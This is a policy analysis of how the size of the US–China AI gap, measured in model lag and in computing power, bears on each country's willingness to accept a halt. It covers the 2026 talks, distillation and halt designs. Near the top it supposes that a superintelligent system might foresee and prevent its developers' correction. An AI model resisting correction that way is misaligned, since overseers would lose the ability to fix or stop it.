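# How the size of the US–China AI gap affects willingness to accept a halt

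## What a halt would ask of the two countries, and where their talks stand

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would outperform the most capable people at practically every kind of intellectual work, from scientific research to military strategy to the design of further AI systems. Nobody has built one, but some people who run AI laboratories expect it soon. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote an essay dated 22 November 2026 titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". According to the US government broadcaster VOA, he found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over systems a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

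Loss of control means an outcome in which AI systems act against human interests and people cannot stop or correct them. The fear of it stems from how AI models are built. Developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, then test it and infer from the tests how it will act elsewhere. Nobody has a dependable way to confirm that inference for situations the tests left out. This is tolerable while models are weaker than their makers, because people can notice and correct faults. A superintelligent system might see a correction coming and prevent it. Some researchers think loss of control is likely enough, and bad enough, that developers should stop short of superintelligence, at least until somebody knows how to control it. Others think the danger is remote or manageable. In the US Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted Wang's essay with a call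 to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence".

An act of Congress would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. If the Chinese companies carried on, the world would face the same danger somewhat later, and the United States would have given up its lead in exchange for the delay. The same would be true in reverse of a halt by China alone. Other countries matter less for now. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on AI safety in China, reports that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank in Beijing, argued in a May essay that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to bring other countries to an effective framework for governing AI. President Donald Trump has also described the two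 as the only serious players. So the proposals that people take most seriously involve both countries.

A halt is a verified, mutual stop to developing AI beyond an agreed level, for a fixed time or until agreed conditions are met. A temporary halt is called a pause. Each part of that definition would be hard for a government to carry out. A mutual stop would require each government to restrain its own companies when they are earning and spending the most. To set a level, the two countries would need a common measure of what an AI system can do, or of how much computing power goes into making it. Verification would require letting foreigners, or instruments that foreigners trust, into data centres that both countries treat as strategic assets. Someone would also have to judge when the conditions for restarting had been met, which would be awkward if one side were keener to restart than the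 other. Existing detailed proposals differ in what they would freeze.

### The words for the gap

A halt would stop the two countries at different levels of AI capability. In late 2026, the United States is the leading state in AI and China is the trailing state. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "obviously the U.S. is ahead", in an interview quoted at length in *Bessent*, by the Epoch Times reporter Frudd (2026). The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time, and the capability gap is the difference between what the two countries' best systems can do.

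That gap is often easier to express as time. If the best Chinese model in December could do what the best American model did in May, the lag would be seven months. The lag describes the past. It does not settle the catch-up time, which is how long China would need to draw level if the United States stopped and China did not. Catch-up could take much longer than the lag if China were short of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. It could also take less time, because following is easier than leading and because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one and passes on part of the stronger model's ability. People who disagree about whether "the gap" is large are sometimes talking about different quantities.

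Breakout is a secret or open return to forbidden development by a party to a halt. The response window is the time the other party then has to detect the breakout and act before it becomes decisive. Both countries would fear that the other could gain a decisive strategic advantage by the end of that window, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The trailing state also worries about lock-in, where an agreement that both sides obey might fix its inferior position in place.

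It is unclear whether the leading state would refuse a halt because it would be giving up its lead, and whether the trailing state would see a halt as permanent inferiority or as release from a race it expects to lose. People disagree about how the size of the gap affects these choices. Some think a wide gap makes a halt easier to accept, because a leading state far in front can take the risk of stopping and a cheating rival would need a long time to overtake it. Others think a narrow gap helps, because countries that are nearly level give up about the same amount by stopping and neither can count on winning. A third view is that the gap does not matter, because a superintelligence that nobody controls would endanger the country that built it as much as the other one.

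### The talks of 2026

Since September the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean artificial intelligence of every kind, including the systems people already use. When American officials speak of a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", they mean talks about AI, not talks about the hypothetical systems that advocates of a halt want to prevent.

The two governments had held one formal dialogue on AI before, in May 2024. Later that year, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*, published in The Standard, describes that agreement as nearly the only cooperation of the period. Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped for two years.

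The talks resumed with Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry gave no agenda, but Bessent said the talks would be "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. He wanted to stop the models from spreading to groups such as hackers, and an agreement of that kind would leave both countries' laboratories working at full speed. The example people had in mind was Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had kept from public release so that hackers could not exploit it. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, came a little closer to the language of restraint when he said the two sides should "check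 brakes before setting off", though this still implies that they would go ahead.

Even the people who argued for these talks asked for much less than a halt. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects, such as technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety and a way to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted the two sides to jointly assess the risk of losing control over AI agents, which would not commit either side to stop creating that risk. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University put reciprocity first and warned that China would not accept "being folded passively" into safety rules that the United States had defined alone. From the American side, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advised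 in July that the talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practice, without negotiation or discussion of export controls. They contrasted this with an arms-control deal, and a verified halt would be a far-reaching deal of that kind.

Bessent had expected the dialogue to begin within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but it took four months. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set up the dialogue and held its first session during trade consultations in New York and Washington on 20–23 September, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement carried in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The officials in charge of AI risk are therefore the two countries' chief trade negotiators, who discuss it through the same channel as tariffs. The American side had come with a proposal for an alert system covering AI incidents serious enough to threaten national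 security, according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. Trump wrote beforehand that super intelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi said at the White House that the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports both remarks. Neither remark is an offer to slow down, though Xi did raise the problem of human control, which worries advocates of a halt.

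The written outcome was short. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) compares the White House text of 25 September with the Chinese text of 26 September, and the two nearly match. The governments establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", schedule the next exchange for November, and agree to open a bilateral channel for incidents. The texts differ on the dialogue's name. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the foreign ministry said only that China "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The disagreement is trivial, but it is a reason for caution about any joint commitment that only American officials have described.

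The White House also did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would owe the other. An incident could be a model that escapes its developers' control, a criminal group's attack with a stolen model, or the case Xiao had raised in May, in which one side mistakes the other's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. A channel is useful in all of these cases, but a government can warn its rival about an accident and continue the work that caused it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sought to limit expectations, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

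On 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent gave the fullest public account so far of what the American side wanted from the talks. Besides the alert channel, he said he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge of the technology. The exchange of testing methods is less certain than the channel, because he described it only as an expectation, while both governments have announced the channel in writing. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

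Six days later the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers, including those they rent in data centres outside China. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report. So Bessent's department was working to keep China short of compute in the same week he travelled to Shenzhen to talk about shared risks. He does not seem to find this contradictory. He thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

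Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' summit. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and to keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent described the most specific result on CNBC the next day, saying the presidents had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

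If the agreement holds, it goes well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also looser, because Biden and Xi had spoken of humans in control of a single, identifiable decision, whereas Bessent spoke of humans being involved, and what counts as a major action is open. VOA reported that the governments put none of it in a written statement. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. He is right, since a country could keep an officer in control of every launch order and still build the most capable AI systems it can.

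Trump went furthest in tone. "Problem is, it may be too super," he told reporters at the White House on 20 November, announcing that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He had long treated regulation as a gift to China, so this was a change, but he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also told the reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and that week he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, concluded in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that the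 United States appears to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage.

Neither government has committed to slow its AI development, for any length of time or above any level, and nothing they have announced gives either side a right to inspect the other. Some of the announced measures could still help with a halt later. The two countries would have to agree on how to test a model before they could agree that one had crossed a line, so exchanging testing methods would be a small but necessary start. A channel for reporting accidents could one day be used to accuse the other side of breakout. It is doubtful that the officials involved see these measures as groundwork for a halt. The next session of the dialogue between He and Bessent was due by the end of November, and a fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year was expected in December, at the G20 summit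 in Miami.

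## How large the gap is in models, in computing power and in time

People who plan for a halt usually express the American lead in months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and cautions that governments' incentives to sign "may depend sensitively" on the gap. Other estimates from 2026 range from a couple of weeks to a year. They vary partly because the gap shifts with every new model, but a good deal of the variation comes from people measuring different things.

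### The lag in months

The seven-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model to date and finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time between the two dates. By this method, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The data for this estimate end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

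Epoch AI's figure for 2026 compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which customers can reach only through the developer's servers. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open model was four months behind the best closed one on average. This is a rough stand-in for the US–China lag because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open and the leading American ones closed. It may work less well in future because, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only as a closed service.

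The four-month estimate also depends on a lenient rule. Epoch's scores are uncertain, so it recalculated them many times on resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The same test results also support an estimate of a little under seven months, because the scores were 8 points apart on average and the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the frontier.

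Measuring the gap in months requires choosing how to match Chinese models to American ones. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model almost never has exactly the same score as an American one. An analyst can match it to the next American model above or below it, or fit a smooth line to each country's results and compare the lines, which scaling01 prefers. In British government tests of hacking skill, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, scored between OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It was about eight months behind if matched to GPT-5 and about five if matched to Claude Opus 4.5.

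The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran those tests, which Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, the two best open models of mid-2026, both Chinese, performed like closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), came closest, performing much like a Claude model released 4.3 months before it. The lag was somewhat longer on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry a long attack through many steps. I would give the ranges more weight than the narrow tasks, because advocates of a halt worry about systems that can pursue a long plan.

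The US government does its own testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each question *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model answers correctly with probability

p = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)

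where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It then reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points mean three times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a difference of more than ten times in the odds.

DeepSeek's published results implied a lag of about two months, while CAISI estimated eight. The estimates differ because the two used different tests. DeepSeek reported benchmarks on which its model was roughly level with the American models. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose questions are not public, and the model did much worse on some of these. CAISI is hardly neutral, since the Trump administration has told it to assess the state of international AI competition. But it fixed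 its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate looks like the sounder measure of general ability.

CAISI's other evaluations also placed Chinese models behind the best American ones. NIST, its parent agency, announced this finding for DeepSeek's models in 2025. That November CAISI reached the same conclusion about Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it called the most capable Chinese model to date. CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2 behind, though it judged it to have been probably the best open-weight model in the world at its release.

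### Why a percentage can shrink while the lag does not

Stanford University's AI Index, a widely read annual survey, said in its 2026 edition that the performance gap "has effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). It put Anthropic's best model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March and said that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. On Epoch's index, by contrast, every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

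Past editions of the AI Index took this comparison from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers and models earn chess-style ratings. If the 2.7 percent also comes from Arena, it is a percentage of a rating of around 1,500, or about 40 points, which means that voters prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. That is a small lead, but voters are judging whether an answer pleases them, and most everyday questions are too easy to show a difference between two strong models.

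Easy questions also make the gap look smaller on ordinary tests, as CAISI's formula shows. Suppose one model has three times another's odds of answering each question correctly. On an easy test where the stronger model gets 99 percent, the weaker one gets 97. On a hard test where the stronger model gets 50 percent, the weaker one gets 25, although the difference in ability is the same. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show a similar pattern. On three mathematics contests it scored 96 or 97 percent, at most three points below GPT-5.5. On an unpublished software test it scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78, and on hard hacking challenges 32 against 71.

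Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported in October that Chinese models trailed by only 3 percent on LiveBench, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Yet DeepSeek's model ranked only sixth, because several models had scores within a few percent of the top. Three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese.

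Developers also train their models to do well on the tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes mild tuning to benchmarks as standard across the industry, and says many companies buy training data for the tests they are behind on. It accepts GLM-5.3's scores as genuine but says the model is probably narrower than its American rivals. Epoch thinks its estimate of four months may be too short for a similar reason, since open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. It adds that leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Anthropic, for example, withheld Mythos from the public, so a comparison of released models would have missed it.

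The lag in months is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Before reasoning models arrived in 2024, the frontier would have taken about 16 months to gain 8 index points, at the 6 points a year that Epoch measured for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, it takes seven months. If AI development speeds up again, China could be fewer months behind even if the capability gap between the two countries' systems stays the same or grows.

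### Whether the gap in models is widening

The shortest estimates of the gap followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, ranked the model third in the world, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, rejected the usual estimate of six to eight months in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks.

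By mid-September Kimi K3 ranked ninth, behind newer models from four American companies, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It had always been weaker at hacking than its overall rank suggested. The Decoder reported that it trailed American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws, although CAISI noted that its estimate for Kimi K3 came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also reported an estimate that the lag could reach nine months, up from the three to six months Mozilla estimated in September.

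| Measure | Earlier reading | Latest reading | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open against closed models, Epoch index (Epoch AI) | 3 months, 2023 to October 2025 | 4 months, January to May 2026 | Slightly wider |
| Narrow cyber tasks, UK AISI (Clark) | 6–10 months, most of 2025 | 4–7 months, mid-2026 | Narrower |
| LiveBench score (Mint) | 15 percent, early 2026 | 3 percent, October 2026 | Narrower |
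| Artificial Analysis index (Tom's Hardware) | China third in the world, July 2026 | 18 points behind, late November 2026 | Wider |

The newest reading, from the Artificial Analysis index, shows a wider gap, but the company changed its method during the autumn, and the tests it added lowered Chinese scores a little further. The narrowing on LiveBench is the weakest evidence in the table, because differences between models shrink as scores approach a test's maximum. A lag of six to eight months seems the best estimate for late 2026. The lag falls sharply for a few weeks whenever a strong Chinese model comes out and grows again with the next American releases.

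### Computing power

The gap in compute is much larger, and the available evidence suggests it is widening. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay arguing for tighter export controls, cites an analysis of the product plans of Nvidia, the dominant American designer of AI chips, and Huawei, its main Chinese rival. According to the analysis, Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures rest on plans that the companies may not meet, and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and wants them to have fewer chips. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, but also the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

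The gap also appears in the specifications of single chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs up to 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs between 35 and 50 quadrillion, depending on the workload. The Huawei chip has half the memory and moves data in and out of it at about a fifth of the speed. The operation counts may not use the same number format, so their ratio is approximate.

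Each country's share of the world's AI compute is harder to estimate. In the list of AI supercomputers compiled for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the United States had about three quarters of the performance and China had 15 percent. The list covered only a small part of world capacity and is now well over a year old. One study that Anthropic cites estimates that if Washington tightened its restrictions, American access to compute would be about 11 times that of China's AI sector, leaving China with about a twelfth of the two countries' combined total. Because this forecast assumes tighter restrictions, it is better read as an upper estimate of the American advantage than as a description of 2026.

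In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. The difference would be smaller if the comparison included larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. Private investment in AI in the United States came to $285.9 billion, according to the Stanford index as reported by Caixin Global (2026).

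One cause of the compute gap is American export controls, which restrict sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits, Chinese factories struggle to produce advanced chips in quantity, and they cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic notes that Beijing had been investing heavily in chipmaking since before the controls, which suggests that China would be behind in manufacturing even without them. But Chinese laboratories could then have bought American chips, so the controls probably explain more of the compute shortage than of the manufacturing weakness.

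Legal purchase is one of three ways Chinese companies still get American chips. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip, but CAISI used H200s for some of its tests of DeepSeek V4. A licence does not guarantee delivery, and it is uncertain how many H200s have reached Chinese laboratories.

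Smuggling is even harder to measure. In the best-documented case, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If proven, the charges would set a minimum, but they give little idea of the total. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

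Renting chips was legal for a long time because the export rules covered their sale, not their use over the internet. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models in Southeast Asian data centres full of restricted chips. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November targeted this practice. There are early signs that renting had mattered. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that Zhipu has delayed model releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. The effect will take months to show up in model scores.

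### How Chinese laboratories stay close

China's lag is shorter than the years one might expect of a country with perhaps a tenth of the compute, partly because a follower needs less. American and Chinese researchers publish many of their methods, and a laboratory that knows an approach works does not have to repeat the experiments that failed. Open weights also help, because a Chinese laboratory can download a rival's model, study it and build on it. Both effects are hard to quantify.

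Epoch estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, and that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶, over a hundred times more, for Grok 4. Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months after Grok 4 and scored 145 on Epoch's index, against Grok 4's 147. Epoch calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and neither estimate includes earlier experiments. But even if the true ratio were a quarter as large, Moonshot would have come close with about a thirtieth of the compute. Anthropic argues that efficiency also depends on compute, because laboratories find better methods by running many experiments. This is plausible for a laboratory at the frontier, but less so for one that can copy methods others have found.

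Developers routinely train new models on the outputs of their own older ones, a practice called distillation. The dispute is about Chinese companies doing this with American models without permission. Anthropic says they have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it. The Korea Times reported that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation. As evidence against them, Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut that spared companies from building their own training data, and a Chinese state-owned outlet that described it as a "back door".

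It seems well established that Chinese laboratories distil American models, but not how much this narrows the gap. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other things. This would make sense, since a laboratory can copy only the answers that the stronger model will give, and American models refuse many requests to attack software. One forecast is that the lag, now three to six months, could grow to nine if the curbs on distillation work. That would mean that distillation shortens the lag by three to six months, but nobody has published a method behind the forecast. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and Washington tightened the rules on rented chips in November, so if Chinese models fall back this winter it will be hard to tell which change caused it. Distillation also needs a stronger model to copy, which affects how long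 China would need to draw level after a halt.

### What each side believes

Governments will decide whether to accept a halt based on how large they believe the gap is. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead, and that Kimi K3 had shaken that confidence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put China's lag at three to 12 months in a report that Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Anthropic said in May that American systems were "at least several months ahead", and that with tighter controls the lead could reach 12 to 24 months by 2028. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile". Bessent considers the United States obviously ahead but gave no number.

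Chinese state media prefer to cite the percentages. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had fallen to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Leaders of Chinese laboratories have tended to be gloomier. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned at the same event that the gap might be widening. An executive at one of China's large cloud companies said the effect of getting restricted American chips was "huge, really huge". Laboratory leaders have a reason to overstate the gap if they want more chips, as officials have a reason to understate it if they want Washington to drop export controls. However, the laboratory leaders' account fits the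 compute figures better.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian examines the reasons, other than the quality of its models, that Americans give for thinking China is catching up, and finds most of them weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the chips to turn the extra power into useful compute. It trains many gifted researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Its supposed advantage in data matters less now that laboratories put more of their compute into the later stages of training, which need specialised data that Chinese companies still often buy from others. Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States would be more comfortable slowing down if it were further ahead, but none had a clear answer when she asked how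 far would be enough.

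## What each kind of halt would freeze, and how its terms could offset the gap

A halt would affect the gap as well as the pace of development. Depending on what the two governments agreed to stop, China might stay six to eight months behind while the agreement lasted, catch up within a year, or keep improving its models with a fixed stock of chips. Most proposals combine a few basic designs: a cap on training compute, a ceiling on what models can do, a ban on some kinds of research, and limits on chips and data centres.

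### Four designs

A cap on training compute is probably the easiest rule to write, because developers know in advance roughly how many operations a training run will take. Its effect on the gap depends on how high it is set. A cap at the level of the largest American runs would stop the United States from training with more compute but leave China free to catch up, if it could find enough chips. A cap far below the compute used for both countries' best models would freeze the gap between existing models, because neither country could train a better replacement. The United States would keep its lead in compute, but that lead would be much less useful, because a laboratory with ten times as many chips could finish a permitted run sooner but could not make it any bigger.

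Better training methods would slowly undo that freeze. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. It proposes a cap of 10²⁴ operations. By Epoch's rough estimate, training xAI's Grok 4 took about 500 times as many. After a little under six years at that rate of improvement, a Chinese laboratory could train a model as good as Grok 4 under the cap as easily as an American one could.

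A ceiling on capability would limit what a model can do, however much compute went into it. If the two governments set the ceiling at the level of the best American model, the United States would have to stop at once, while China could continue until it reached that level. The United States would give up its whole lead in models, while China would give up only the chance to go further. The compute gap would stay as it was. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they use compute as a stand-in because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A laboratory might learn that it had broken a capability rule only after it had trained the forbidden model.

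Limits on compute leave a loophole, because better methods get more capability out of the same chips. Banning research into those methods would close it and, if both countries complied, freeze the capability gap. Which country gave up more would depend on what counted as research. If Chinese laboratories could still study and copy what American ones had already worked out, they would keep most of the advantage of being the follower, and the United States would lose its main way of staying ahead. If the ban covered copying too, China would lose its easiest way of catching up. Either version would be harder to check than a cap on compute, because inspectors would have to track people as well as buildings, though Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

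Some people would restrict publication as well. When the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, announced its own slowdown plan in July 2026, a reader replied by proposing security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advances, with Chinese and American officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Without the exchange of officials, secrecy would favour the leading state, which has more secrets worth keeping. But another reader pointed out that the exchange would let both governments learn of any method efficient enough to run in hiding, and each could then use it without the other knowing.

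Limits on chips and data centres directly affect the compute gap. A freeze at present numbers would keep the American share of world capacity near three-quarters, a figure that the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, also gives for May 2025. Because the compute gap seems to be widening, China might end up with a larger share under a freeze than without one, and American companies would have to abandon far more construction than Chinese ones. But China would lose the prospect of one day making enough chips of its own.

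Models would keep improving on the remaining chips, but more slowly. One person who worked on the AI Futures Project's plan thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if research continued. Leahy and Alfour, writing for ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, criticise the version now popular in American politics, a ban on new data centres in the United States. They argue in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that people could still build dangerous AI under such a ban. The ban would also narrow the compute gap entirely by holding back the United States, because it would not bind China.

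| What the halt limits | Gap in models | Gap in compute | Who gives up more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, capped far below today's best models | Freezes, then fades if methods improve | Stays, but counts for less | United States, which trains the largest models |
| Capability, with a common ceiling at the American level | Closes | Stays | United States |
| Research into better methods | Freezes if the ban covers copying, narrows if it does not | Stays | China if the ban covers copying, otherwise the United States |
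| Chips and data centres, held at present numbers | Can still move either way | Freezes | China in future rank, the United States in planned construction |

### A worked example

Suppose the leading state's best model scores 100 on an agreed scale, and the frontier rises by 12 points a year. The trailing state is six months behind, so its best model scores 94. The leading state has 100 units of compute and the trailing state has 20, about the ratio that Pilz and colleagues found in their 2025 list of AI supercomputers. For simplicity, neither state adds compute during the halt.

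| | Leading state's best model | Trailing state's best model |
|---|---|---|
| Day of signing | 100 | 94 |
| Two years later, no halt and a steady lag | 124 | 118 |
| Two years later, freeze in place | 100 | 94 |
| Two years later, common ceiling at 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under a freeze in place, the trailing state is still six points behind after two years. Its lag, by the usual definition, has grown from six months to 30, because the leading state passed the trailing state's score of 94 six months before the halt began. The lag in months would therefore misrepresent the balance between the two countries during any long halt.

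Under the common ceiling, the trailing state has six points to gain. At its old speed that takes six months, which is also how long Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States stopped alone. It might well take longer, because the trailing state's old speed came partly from following a leader that kept advancing. It would have no newer models to learn from, but the leader's existing models would already be at the ceiling it needs to reach. Even if it slowed to a quarter of its old speed, it would draw level by the end of the second year.

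The two arrangements also differ in what happens when the halt ends. After a common ceiling, the two states would start level, but the leading state could expect to pull ahead again because it has five times the compute under either arrangement. If the halt collapsed and both countries raced at their old speed towards a dangerous system at 112 points, the leading state would be 12 months away from it. The trailing state would be 18 months away after a freeze in place and 12 after a common ceiling, so the common ceiling would have removed the leading state's six-month margin.

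A ceiling can also rise. If both countries may climb to a limit that starts at 100 and goes up by 6 points a year, and the trailing state can improve by 12, it draws level after

6 ÷ (12 − 6) = 1 year

at a score of 106. With a ceiling that rises by 9 points a year, the same calculation gives two years. So the two governments could choose roughly when they became equal by choosing how fast to raise the limit.

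### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. They want the halt to last until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which they think could take decades.

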